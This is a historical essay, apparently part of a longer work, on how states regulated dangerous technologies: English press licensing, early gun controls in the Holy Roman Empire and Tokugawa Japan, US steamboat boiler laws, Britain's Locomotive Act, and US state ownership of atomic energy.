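From 1559 to 1695, with a few gaps, English law required printers to get official approval for each new book. In Japan, the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power in 1603, supervised the smiths who made the country's best guns. These cases can provide more evidence about enforcement than early flight can, because presses and guns worked and many people wanted to use them. The controls were mostly reactive, since pamphlets had already stirred up rebels and guns had already killed a great many people.

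### The guild that policed the presses

In 1557 Queen Mary gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. The charter allowed only the company's members and people with special royal permission to print anything for sale in England. The privilege was exclusive, like Gusmão's, but it belonged to a whole trade. A member who entered a title in the company's register got the sole right to print it.

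The charter's preamble cites heretical and seditious books as the reason for granting it, so some historians think the stationers agreed to watch the presses in return for a monopoly. Deazley (2008) doubts this in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*. The guild had been asking for a charter since 1542, and it wanted much the same things as other guilds. When the Protestant Elizabeth confirmed the charter in 1559, she even left in its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which would have been an odd oversight if she saw it mainly as a tool of censorship.

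Elizabeth also ordered a church commission to license books, but for years few printers sought licences. Deazley cites one count of about 50 licences among 1,600 entries in the company's register from 1557 to 1571, and another in which 3 per cent of entries had church approval in the 1560s and 42 per cent in the 1580s. Registration protected printers' sales, so they had much more reason to register a book with the company than to take it to a bishop.

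The queen had meanwhile given a few stationers sole rights to whole classes of books, such as Bibles, law books and almanacs. In 1577 the other printers complained that no more than ten men controlled the most profitable titles. John Wolfe led a group who printed these books anyway, and he went to prison in 1582 for insisting that anyone could print any lawful book. He gave up his campaign in return for membership of the company and a share in the rights to the ABC and the catechism.

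The leading stationers then asked the Privy Council, the queen's chief ministers, to protect their privileges. In a petition quoted in Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008), they warned that heresy and treason would spread if every man could print, but not "if onlie knowne men doo prynte". The Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and judges, issued its decree seven weeks later. Printers had to report their presses to the Stationers' Company, and nobody could set up a new one until the number of printers had fallen. The decree banned presses outside London except at Oxford and Cambridge. The company's wardens could seize an illegal press and have it sawn in pieces or battered at a forge.

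### From manuscript to printed book

A new decree in 1637 made the system much more detailed, and Parliament copied most of it in the Licensing Act of 1662. British History Online's *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing* gives the full text. To publish a book legally under the Act, people had to go through roughly these steps:

1. The author or bookseller found an approved printer. The archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London chose the master printers, whose number was to fall to twenty, besides those who worked for the king and the universities. Each promised to forfeit £300 if he printed anything unlicensed, and most could keep only two presses.
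2. Someone took the manuscript to the right licenser. Senior judges read law books, a secretary of state read history and politics, and the Earl Marshal read heraldry. The archbishop, the bishop or a university read nearly everything else.
3. The licenser certified that the book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good manners. He could keep a copy to check that nobody changed the text afterwards.
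4. The printer or bookseller entered the title in the Stationers' register.
5. The printer put the licence at the front of the book and added his own name.

The wardens, with a constable, could search any house or shop at any time if they had reason to suspect illegal printing there. Royal messengers had the same power. Both needed a special warrant to search the house of a peer or of anyone outside the book trade. A printer who broke the Act was barred from the trade for three years, and for life after a second offence. This was milder than the decree of 1637, under which anyone who set up an unauthorised press faced the pillory and a whipping through the streets of London.

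The rules also covered printers' suppliers. Carpenters, smiths and type founders had to tell the company who the buyer was before they made a press, its ironwork or any type. The decree allowed only four type founders and named them (Rushworth prints the full text in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*). Deazley (2008) writes in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* that the Act dropped the regulations on type founding, but the Act's text keeps the limit of four.

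States could probably control printing more effectively through type than through presses. A carpenter and a smith could build a press together, but casting thousands of matching metal letters took rarer skills. Type also wore out, and the type founders who replaced it were likely to know who was printing.

Limiting the number of master printers left trained men without work. According to both the decree and the Act, these men were responsible for much of the secret printing "in corners". To keep them busy, the Act required a master who had no journeyman (a trained printer working for wages) to take on one who asked, even if the master had no work for him. The rule burdened masters, but its reasoning was sound, because a government that restricts a trade should consider what the people it excludes will do with their skills.

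### Milton and the censors

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in July 1641, during its quarrel with Charles I, and the decree lapsed. Parliament brought licensing back with an order in June 1643, complaining that people had set up so many private presses that "no industry could be sufficient" to find them all. The poet John Milton, who had recently published a pamphlet on divorce without a licence, replied in November 1644.

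Milton, in *Areopagitica*, makes four main arguments:

- Licensing has a bad pedigree. Athens and Rome punished some books after they appeared, but it was the popes and the Inquisition who first required approval in advance.
- Reading bad books can do good, because people learn to recognise error by meeting it.
- Licensing does not work. A royalist newspaper that attacked Parliament was circulating in London every week despite the order.
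- Licensing discourages learning and keeps people from discovering new truths. A scholar has to submit years of work to an official who may understand it less well than he does.

Milton agreed that the state should watch books and "do sharpest justice on them as malefactors" if they did harm. He also did not challenge the part of the order that protected publishers' rights. He objected to making everyone get permission before printing, and wanted to replace this anticipatory check on each book with a reactive one.

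The censors could reasonably reply that a printer can sell a thousand copies of a pamphlet before a court hears about it, and that the author may be anonymous. If the pamphlet starts a riot, punishing the printer does nothing for the people who were hurt. Charles II went further in 1662, when his secretary of state told the Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the recent rebellion. The preamble to that year's Licensing Act says the surest remedy was to reduce the number of presses.

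The king's account is doubtful. The crisis that led to civil war began with riots in Edinburgh against a new prayer book on 23 July 1637, twelve days after the Star Chamber had issued its strictest printing decree. English licensing did not apply in Scotland, and it did not stop the quarrel from spreading to England. The many pamphlets published after 1641 may well have made a settlement harder to reach, but that is a much weaker claim than the king's.

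Milton's optimism is also questionable. In *The Areopagitica* he writes that truth needs no "licensings to make her victorious", but he offers little evidence that truth usually wins. He also made an exception for Catholicism, which he wanted to eliminate, according to the study guide LitCharts. In 1651 he served for a time as licenser of a government newspaper. His practical argument holds up better, since Parliament itself had admitted that it could not find the presses.

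### Why licensing ended in 1695

The Licensing Act was in force from 1662 to 1679 and again from 1685. In early 1695 the Commons left it off a list of expiring laws to renew. The Lords put it back. On 17 April the Commons agreed on eighteen reasons for refusing to renew it, which appear in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. The Lords gave way the next day.

The Commons' first reason was that the Act had "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". It set no particular penalty for seditious books and left their authors to the ordinary courts, which could punish them without the Act. This objection was slightly unfair, because a printer who broke the Act could lose his living, and the Commons complained later in the same list that the penalties were excessive. But the harshest detail in the Act did concern the business of bookselling.

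Most of the other reasons are about trade. The Stationers had a monopoly on most of the classical authors, charged too much and printed them badly. Customs officers were not allowed to open a package of books until a scholar and a stationer arrived, so an importer's stock might rot on the quay. The officers also could not tell that a package held books without opening it. One clause let a single printer, John Streater, print whatever he liked.

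Two of the objections would apply to almost any licensing system. The Act set no fee for a licence, so licensers could charge what they wanted. It also banned "offensive" books without defining the word. The Commons remarked that if the Catholic James II had kept his throne, officials would have treated books against Catholicism as offensive. Each new government inherits the power to approve books, and it may disagree with the previous one about which books are dangerous.

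Many of these complaints came from the philosopher John Locke, whose friend Edward Clarke presented the list to the Commons. Locke mentioned the liberty to print, but he was much angrier about the price and quality of Latin texts, and called the stationers "dull wretches". Deazley concludes that the Commons let the Act lapse mainly because of the company's hold on the trade, and that it had little interest in free speech as such.

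It is hard to say how much the system suppressed. One historian estimates that between 1603 and 1625 the authorities tried to suppress fewer than 1 per cent of books or punish the people behind them. The censors may have been lax, or authors may have avoided writing what they knew nobody would license. The benefits to the stationers are much clearer. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*, quotes a judgement that all but two of the decree's provisions served the London monopolies.

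After the Act lapsed, printers set up in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The government could still prosecute people for seditious libel, much as Milton had recommended. The disorder the censors had predicted did not follow, although England was more settled in 1695 than in 1641. The stationers lobbied for new protection and in 1710 got the Statute of Anne, the first copyright law, which gave authors rights of their own for a limited time.

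### Who had influence over the rules?

Cinar (2025), in *Understanding technology regulation through history*, looks for general patterns in this story, from the arrival of the press in the 1470s to 1710. He is a doctoral candidate in law at McGill University, and his paper appeared in the *Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice*. He finds four patterns:

- The state supported printing at first and restricted it once it seemed threatening.
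- Interest groups shaped the rules, sometimes as rivals and sometimes as allies.
- When the Crown and the Stationers formed an alliance, it took a shock from outside to correct the results.
- Economic power mattered most in deciding what the rules were.

Cinar concludes that people needed both money and a direct stake in the technology to influence its regulation, and that preventing monopoly and censorship required many different groups to take part so that they could check one another.

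The first lesson fits Wolfe's campaign well. His printers had an obvious stake but little money, and the company ended their revolt by giving Wolfe a share of the profits. It fits Locke's case less well. He had a stake as an author and a buyer of books, but his influence came from a friend in Parliament and good arguments.

The second lesson is plausible but harder to establish from this history. For most of the period the Crown and the company made the rules between them, and England got both monopoly and censorship. Licensing ended in 1695, when more people had a say. But this is one major change in one country, and the revolution of 1688 had already strengthened Parliament against the Crown. A wider range of groups might also have agreed on different restrictions. The Parliament of 1643 had fought the king over his powers, yet it restored licensing and protected the Stationers' rights.

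Cinar sees parallels with AI, where some proposed laws would also require a licence, but he offers the history as a way to notice recurring patterns and does not prescribe policies. He also does not address how consistently officials enforced the early laws. This is a large gap when judging whether licensing worked, because the English rules were often much stricter than their enforcement.

### The emperor and the self-igniting gun

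The usual handgun of the early sixteenth century was the matchlock, which fired when a smouldering cord touched the powder. The cord glowed, smelled and burned down, so nobody could keep a matchlock ready to fire under a cloak. The wheel-lock, which appeared soon after 1500, used sparks instead of a burning cord. Its owner wound up a spring in advance, and the trigger released a steel wheel that struck sparks from pyrite, so the gun could stay loaded and hidden until he wanted it.

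Self-igniting guns soon proved dangerous. According to an Augsburg chronicle, a young man in Constance was handling one in 1515 when it went off and shot a woman through the chin. In 1517 the Holy Roman Emperor Maximilian I banned such guns in his Austrian lands, and he tried to extend the ban the following year. He was worried that criminals could carry them unnoticed.

Popular accounts differ on what he prohibited. The Boise Gun Club, which dates the decree to the first days of November 1517, describes a ban on civilians owning wheel-locks. Lonely Machines' *gun control renaissance style* (2007) compares his edicts with a 1523 ordinance from the Italian city of Ferrara, which called the guns "devilish arms" and made carrying one without permission punishable by the loss of a hand. The difference between banning ownership and banning carrying matters for enforcement, because a watchman can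 stop an armed man in the street but has to search houses to find guns kept at home.

Other rulers restricted ordinary guns. Bohemia's law code of 1500 forbade people to take handguns hunting, and Nicholson (2010) thinks this affected nobles as well as peasants. An ordinance of 1524 covered a small group of gun crimes, and Nicholson calls it Bohemia's most comprehensive effort until then to control how people used handguns. Maximilian's ban was unusual because it singled out one new mechanism, the wheel-lock. It came within about fifteen years of the invention, before wheel-locks were common, so it comes closest to anticipatory regulation among these early gun laws.

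Maximilian's decree did not stop the wheel-lock. By the 1540s German cavalry were carrying wheel-lock pistols, because a rider could not easily manage a burning cord. In 1584 an assassin with hidden pistols shot dead William of Orange, the leader of the Dutch revolt, which was the kind of danger Maximilian had foreseen. But the emperor had limited power over the princes and cities of his empire, where the gunsmiths worked, and rulers who worried about hidden pistols also wanted them for their own troops. The high price of a wheel-lock probably did more than any decree to keep it away from ordinary robbers.

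### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought matchlocks to Japan in 1543, and local smiths soon began copying them. In the civil wars of the next half-century, lords armed thousands of foot soldiers with guns. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the last of these wars, and his family ruled for more than 250 years.

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that Japan did something almost unique in turning back from guns to the sword. In his account, the shoguns restricted gunmaking without ever banning guns outright. They began in 1607 by bringing the leading gunsmiths under central control, mainly at Kunitomo near Lake Biwa. A commissioner in the capital had to approve every order, and he approved hardly any except the government's own. By the early eighteenth century, Perrin writes, the government ordered 35 large guns from Kunitomo one year and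 250 small ones the next, for a warrior class of about half a million.

Perrin gave several reasons why this was possible. The samurai, the hereditary warriors, were numerous and disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman. Japan was hard to invade, so it could safely fall behind in weaponry. Swords also had great symbolic value, and guns seemed foreign. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that a society can choose to abandon a technology.

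Specialists have mostly rejected his conclusion. Conrad Totman, a historian of Japan, criticised it in a review soon after the book came out. David Howell's article *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against the boar and deer that ate their crops. In some domains villagers had more guns than the lord's own soldiers. The shogunate also required lords to supply gunners in wartime in proportion to their income, which is hard to reconcile with giving up the gun.

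The critics seem to be right about this. Perrin's production figures cover only what the shogunate bought from one group of smiths, and smiths elsewhere, notably in the port of Sakai, had other customers. One would also expect low orders in peacetime, since a well-kept matchlock lasts a long time. There was hardly any fighting for two centuries after the siege of Osaka in 1615 and the defeat of a large rebellion at Shimabara in 1638.

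Japan still controlled guns. Guards on the roads to Edo, the shogun's capital, checked travellers for firearms, which made it harder for a rival lord to gather weapons there. In 1687 the shogun Tsunayoshi ordered a survey of guns in the villages. Officials registered some for hunters and others for scaring animals, often with only blanks, and confiscated many of the rest. Later shoguns were less strict, partly because farmers needed guns to protect their fields.

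These rules mainly served the Tokugawa, who wanted to keep other lords from rebelling, and they may have helped to preserve the peace. But the peace had many other causes. For example, the shoguns made lords live part of the time in Edo and leave their families there. Habit also mattered. Until the nineteenth century, peasants and officials seldom fired at each other during rural protests, even when the peasants owned guns.

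Japan's gun controls collapsed after American warships arrived in 1853, when both the shogunate and the lords rushed to buy or make modern guns. Crime and rebellion at home had little to do with the collapse. Some of those lords used their new guns to help overthrow the shogunate in 1868. Japan could do without better guns as long as foreign powers left it alone, but few countries can count on that.

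### Few makers, but many owners

English printing and Japanese gunmaking both relied on a fairly small number of skilled makers who could be inspected. In England, presses were bulky and noisy, and the four legal type founders worked under a guild that knew the trade. In Japan, Kunitomo's gunsmiths lived close together and depended on one large customer. Wheel-lock makers were also skilled, but they worked in many cities under many rulers, and Maximilian had no guild or body of officials that could visit them all.

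Restricting who could make guns or print books did not remove those already in circulation. Guns from Japan's civil wars stayed in villages for generations, so the shogunate also had to register owners. Printed works were harder to control, because one hidden press could print a pamphlet overnight and anyone with a surviving copy could reprint it. English printers could also work abroad, especially in the Netherlands, and smuggle their books home. Few guns were smuggled into Japan, because from 1641 the shogunate allowed Europeans to trade only at Nagasaki.

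The inspectors' interests affected what they looked for. The Stationers knew how to find an illegal press, but they had more reason to pursue a rival who copied their psalm books than a customer who ordered a seditious pamphlet. Roger L'Estrange, who supervised the press for Charles II, thought the booksellers and printers were themselves undermining the controls. A government that uses an industry's experts to police it can get good information, but it also needs someone outside the trade to check which offences the inspectors are ignoring.

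## Why did steam boilers explode for decades before effective laws were passed?

On 9 June 1816 a boiler on the steamboat *Washington* blew out at one end near Marietta, Ohio, and the scalding water killed several of the crew. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, by which time explosions had killed at least 2,500 people. The law was entirely a reaction to actual explosions, whereas Lana and Pluche had to imagine the dangers of flight. The delay is odd because committees in London and Philadelphia had recommended some of the law's main measures in 1817.

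### How a boiler fails

By the 1840s a typical steamboat on the Mississippi or the Ohio had up to seven boilers, lying side by side. Each was a wrought-iron cylinder about 42 inches across and a quarter of an inch thick, with a fire at one end and two flues, or pipes, carrying hot gases through the water. The steam inside tries to split the cylinder along its length, and the stress in the iron is

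stress = pr/t

where p is the pressure, r the radius and t the thickness of the plate. At 110 pounds per square inch, which later became the legal limit for a boiler of this size, the stress is 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron broke at about 50,000, which sounds like a comfortable margin. But a single row of rivets left a seam with little more than half the strength of the plate, so the real margin was about three.

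Bad iron could use up much of that. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in 1840 that one plate might be seven or eight times as strong as another that looked just as good. Rust and age weakened the plates further.

The safety valve was supposed to limit the pressure in the boiler. A weight held it shut until the steam pushed hard enough to lift it, but an engineer who wanted more speed could add to the weight, and a neglected valve could stick. The pressure could then rise until another part of the boiler failed.

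Low water was harder to notice. Water keeps the iron around it fairly cool, but a flue above the waterline can become red-hot and lose most of its strength. On early steamboats the main engine drove the feed pumps, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat did, while the fires kept burning. Passengers also tended to crowd to one side at a landing, which tilted the boat and made water run from the higher boilers into the lower ones. The Senate committee found that 19 of the 23 explosions it examined on British steamers had happened while the vessel was stopped or just starting.

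A burst boiler did so much damage because of the hot water in it. At 110 pounds of pressure, water boils at about 344°F. If the shell tears open, the pressure drops and roughly a seventh of the water turns to steam, which takes up about 1,700 times as much space as it did as water. When the steamboat *Knoxville* exploded at New Orleans in December 1850, one of its boilers flew through the cabin of the next boat and landed in another. Its iron safe passed over two boats and hit a third (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

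### Counting the dead

The Senate committee counted 272 steamboat accidents in the United States up to early 1840, with 1,921 deaths. Explosions caused 103 of the accidents and 886 of the deaths. In December 1840, Van Tyne's *Steamboat Accidents, Loss of Life, &c*, a schedule printed for the House, listed 185 accidents and 1,733 deaths since 1830. In 1848 the commissioner of patents counted 233 explosions and 2,562 deaths since 1816. The historian John G. Burke used the commissioner's figures in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966). All these totals are rough, partly because nobody knew how many people were on board. Estimates for the *Moselle*, which blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, range from 120 deaths to more than 180.

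Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, dispute Burke's account of a failing unregulated system, because the danger per mile travelled was already falling. By their figures for the western rivers, explosions killed about 850 people in 1831-40 and 1,050 in 1841-50, but travel grew so much that deaths per million person-miles fell from 0.19 to 0.09. Steamboats were about as dangerous per mile as American cars would be in the 1920s.

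Both views seem partly right. Boilers were getting safer without much help from the law, but more people were dying, and many of the deaths were avoidable. Voters also knew about the disasters but not that the risk per mile was falling.

### The advice of 1817 and the experiments of the 1830s

In April 1817 an explosion on a steam packet at Norwich, in England, killed about nine people, and the House of Commons set up a select committee. The committee blamed poor construction and an overloaded safety valve. It recommended that passenger boats have boilers of wrought iron or copper, that a skilled engineer inspect them, and that each boiler have two safety valves, one of them out of the crew's reach. Parliament did not turn these recommendations into law. In Philadelphia a city council committee also wanted a second, locked valve and proposed testing boilers much as gunsmiths tested barrels.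 The council sent the advice to the state legislature, which ignored it.

Alabama required inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. But a state could apply its law only to travel within its borders, so these laws were of little use on a river that ran past ten states. The Supreme Court had confirmed in 1824 that Congress could regulate navigation between states, but Congress lacked the will to use that power for years afterward.

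In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed up to sixty people, and Congress asked the Treasury to report on the causes. The Treasury funded experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society of mechanics and scientists. Historians usually consider this the first federal research grant. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the work and put the cost of the experiments at about $1,500. His team watched water boil in a small glass boiler, heated an iron one in a brick furnace and blew up others in a quarry. A second team measured the strength of boiler metals at high temperatures.

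The experiments disproved three common beliefs:

- **Exploding gas.** Some people thought that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. The team found that the water did not split.
- **Flashing water.** Others thought that water injected into very hot, dry steam turned into steam so fast that it burst the boiler. In fact the pressure fell, and it fell further when the team injected more water.
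- **Sudden pressure.** Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could cause an explosion. The team raised the pressure slowly, and the boiler exploded just as violently.

The institute reported in 1836 and 1837 and recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and penalties for misuse. But it printed only 500 separate copies of its findings, and few people on the rivers seem to have read them. Even the Senate committee of 1840 partly attributed many explosions to water spraying into overheated steam and suddenly boiling, an explanation Bache's team had disproved four years earlier. Long extracts from the findings reached a wider audience in 1849, when the commissioner of patents included them in his own report and had 10,000 copies printed.

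### Why Congress waited

Opponents of regulation argued that owners would look after their boilers because an explosion would destroy their boats, and that engineers would be careful because an explosion could kill them. The Senate committee replied convincingly that owners usually left the running of the boat to agents, who might judge their success by the dividends. It added that insurance covered some of an owner's loss but did nothing for the passengers, and that engineers who worked beside danger every day stopped noticing it.

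The argument from self-interest had some merit. Boilers became safer before 1852, probably in part because owners wanted to keep their boats and customers. But self-interest worked too slowly, and it worked worst where an owner had little at stake or an engineer did not understand the risk.

A second objection was that government had no right to interfere with private property. When the Treasury's first investigators went to the rivers in 1830, owners and officers refused to help and told them explosions were none of the government's business. Most opponents in Congress were Democrats, but the Democratic presidents Andrew Jackson and Martin Van Buren both supported legislation.

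A stronger objection was that nobody knew why boilers exploded, but it justified less delay than it seemed to. An inspector can test whether a boiler will hold a given pressure without knowing what causes explosions, as both committees had recognised in 1817. Not knowing the causes was a bigger problem for rules about how to run a boiler, and Congress got one of these rules badly wrong.

Disasters eventually overcame the resistance. An explosion in New York harbour in 1824 led to the first debate in the House, and the explosion of the *Helen McGregor* led to the experiments. The Senate passed a bill early in 1838, but the House did not act until after the *Moselle* exploded.

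### The law of 1838

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which became law on 7 July 1838, required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months by inspectors appointed by a federal judge. The inspector had to say whether the boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the law specified no method for determining this. Owners paid the inspector $5 per inspection, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. A Senate committee found that some inspectors had signed certificates without going aboard, for which the law set no penalty.

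The Act relied more on punishment after an accident. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, the court would presume the owner negligent unless he proved otherwise. This rule favoured victims, but few sued, and many owners could not have paid.

One clause of the 1838 law may have made explosions more likely. It ordered the master to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. The committee pointed out that escaping steam uses up water, so the level can fall below the flues if nobody pumps in more. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the law on explosions or deaths.

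### Inspectors, pressure tests and licences

The U.S. Congress replaced this system on 30 August 1852. The new Act created nine supervising inspectors, each paid $1,500 a year, to oversee local boards, and the government now paid for inspections. A board that refused to certify a boat had to give its reasons in writing, and no other board could inspect the boat until the owner had fixed the faults.

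The main check was a yearly hydrostatic test. Inspectors filled the boiler with cold water and pumped in more until the pressure reached one and a half times the working limit, so a boiler allowed 110 pounds per square inch was tested at 165. Cold water stores little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler would leak or split without exploding. Makers had to stamp their names and the quality of the iron on every plate. The feed pumps had to work whether or not the boat was moving, and inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a valve faced a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison.

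The Act required engineers and pilots to hold a licence and renew it every year, so it covered the people running the machine as well as the machine itself, as aviation certification later would. A steamboat captain who saw the *Knoxville* explode wrote that the boat's engineer had refused to buy a pamphlet about explosions that same day, saying he understood his business.

The law passed partly because it benefited owners. Western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and many businessmen supported licences for engineers. Congress also dropped the presumption that an explosion proved negligence. The law did not cover ferries, tugs and small canal boats. A supporter writing in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* in 1853 blamed this on opposition from the shipowner Cornelius Vanderbilt and others.

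Officials enforced the law, but unevenly. In July 1853 Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that inspectors had been too easy on owners. By 1860 enforcement looked more serious. Benjamin Crawford, the supervising inspector for the district around Pittsburgh, reported in Scientific American's *Cause of Boiler Explosions* that in one year his inspectors had examined 205 boats, granted 1,024 licences and refused or revoked 30, mostly for drinking. They also found 11 defective boilers and reported 12 violations for prosecution, and no boiler exploded in the district that year.

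The inspectors also backed the Evans safety guard, which used a metal alloy that melted when a boiler overheated. The Treasury had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855, but Bernhardt writes that it apparently did not work well. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances", partly because they disliked giving up control of their machinery, and their resistance ended the device's use by the early 1860s.

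### How much did the law of 1852 help?

The Act took effect at the start of 1853. The rates and distances given by Langlois and colleagues imply these totals for boiler explosions on the western rivers:

| | 1845-52 | 1853-60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, million person-miles | 12,035 | 20,752 | +72% |
| Explosions | 103 | 47 | −54% |
| Deaths | 1,191 | 578 | −51% |
| Deaths per million person-miles | 0.099 | 0.028 | −72% |

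The law doesn't explain all of this improvement, because boilers were already getting safer. At the average rate of 1845-52, there would have been about 178 explosions over the next eight years of travel. Langlois and colleagues' projection of the earlier trend implies about 131. There were actually 47. The existing trend therefore accounts for roughly a third of the improvement, and something that changed around 1852 accounts for the rest.

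The 1852 law probably caused the drop in explosions, but better equipment arrived at nearly the same time. Pumps with their own engines, which kept water flowing while a boat was stopped, became common just before 1852, as did glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends. When Langlois and colleagues moved the break in their model to other years, they found no significant drop in 1848 or 1850 and weaker drops in 1854 and 1856. This pattern fits the law better than a gradual spread of new pumps. The model's projection of explosions without the break is less reliable for later years, and by 1860 it was only about four above the actual number.

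They suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Their results don't really support this, because the clear break comes after inspections began, not after the Franklin Institute's reports. Research may have contributed to the long decline before the law, but few practical engineers had seen the findings before 1849.

The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) reports a smaller improvement, with steamboat deaths falling to 65 per cent of the earlier total in the eight years after the Act. That figure probably includes deaths from other kinds of accident, which boiler inspections could not prevent. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* attributes 308 deaths that year to collisions and 138 to explosions.

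The worst explosion came under the new system, in April 1865, when the *Sultana* blew up near Memphis and more than 1,500 people died, many of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. Inspectors had limited how many passengers she could carry, but nobody enforced the limit. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, notes that her certificate allowed 376 passengers and that she was carrying about 2,300 people.

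These laws mostly did not cover boilers on land. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes how explosions in Britain killed many people and led to several official inquiries but not to regular state inspection. Private associations and insurers inspected boilers instead. In the United States, boilers were still exploding about once a day in 1897. According to an article kept by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, state legislators who rejected inspection laws argued that the laws would burden people who used portable boilers on farms and oil wells. Design World reports that a public outcry came only after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905.

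### A man with a red flag

Britain was much stricter with steam engines that used the roads. Most were heavy traction engines that hauled loads and powered farm machinery. People complained that they frightened horses and damaged the roads. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each engine needed a crew of at least three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and drivers of horses, and signal the engine's driver to stop when necessary.

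Having someone walk ahead with a flag was a nuisance for a traction engine but not absurd, since the engine was slow anyway and a bolting horse could kill its rider. In 1878 Parliament dropped the general requirement for a flag and let the walker go 20 yards ahead.

The law covered any road vehicle not driven by animal power, so when inventors built light petrol cars that could do 15 miles an hour, the cars had to follow a man on foot. Parliament had not foreseen these cars in 1865, let alone decided that they were dangerous. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons and allowed them 14 miles an hour, which officials cut to 12. People often call this the repeal of the Locomotive Act, although heavy engines stayed under separate rules.

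Critics have long blamed the Act for Britain's late start in motoring. French firms were selling cars by 1891, while a British maker could hardly test one legally on a public road, which must have discouraged some inventors and investors. But high tolls and competition from railways had largely put the steam coaches of the 1830s out of business before 1865, so the Act can't explain their failure. American makers had also sold very few cars by 1896, though the United States had no national law of this kind.

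British firms later largely caught up. In 1913 they built about 34,000 motor vehicles, compared with about 45,000 in France, and were ahead of Germany. Such growth would be expected if the law had been holding the industry back, but it also makes lasting damage unlikely. The Act probably delayed British motoring by a few years, mainly between the arrival of the first practical cars in the late 1880s and the change in the law.

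## What happened when the state owned a dangerous technology?

American shipowners after 1852 could keep boilers that passed inspection, but after 1946 no American could own plutonium. The federal government had built the country's atomic industry during the Second World War, in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project, and Congress kept the most dangerous parts of it in public hands. In the summer of 1946, American diplomats proposed handing those parts to an international body. Their plan failed, so only national ownership can be judged by its results.

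### What the government owned

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the wartime plants, materials and bombs to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms into part of the industry.

| | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Firms could mine it but needed a licence to sell it or pass it on | Much the same |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | The government owned all of it and lent some out | The government still owned all of it, but licensed firms could use it as fuel |
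| Plants that make these materials | The government owned all but small research plants | Firms could own some under licence |
| Power reactors | In effect closed to private owners | Firms could build and own them under licence |
| Bombs | Government only | Government only |

Enriched uranium contains an unusually large share of uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Under the first Act, laboratories could borrow it, but the Commission could not lend anyone enough for a bomb and had to take it back from borrowers who ignored its safety standards. Contractors ran the big plants under frequent inspection. Most reactors make some plutonium as they run, and the Commission could not license a private reactor that did so except for research, so private power stations were impractical.

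Taking ownership was easy in 1946 because there was almost no private industry to buy out. Congress acknowledged in the Atomic Energy Act that nobody yet knew how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and it expected to revise the law. Starting with state ownership was a reasonable response to the Collingridge dilemma, because it is easier for a government to hand plants over to private firms later than to take them back.

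The Act covered private atomic bombs before any private person had made one. But the government that now owned all the bombs was the only one to have killed people with them in war. The Act restrained that government mainly by requiring the president to approve bomb production at least once a year. Even civilian custody of the weapons did not last. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the armed forces came to hold most of the arsenal, though they could use it only with the president's authority.

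### Information that was secret from birth

Under the Act, "restricted data" meant all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, or using these materials to generate power. It stayed secret unless the Commission decided that publishing it was safe. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret automatically, so people later called it "born secret". Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it.

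Congress had started from a more open position. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an earlier bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which the final Act replaced with "Control of Information". News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke between the two versions, in February 1946.

The Act also stopped the Commission from sharing industrial information with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The ban covered Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb and whose leaders had a wartime promise of further cooperation. The Act gave Britain another reason to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952, though it might well have built one anyway.

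Secrecy confused the American government too. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a January 1946 war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, to attack 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year, the United States had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

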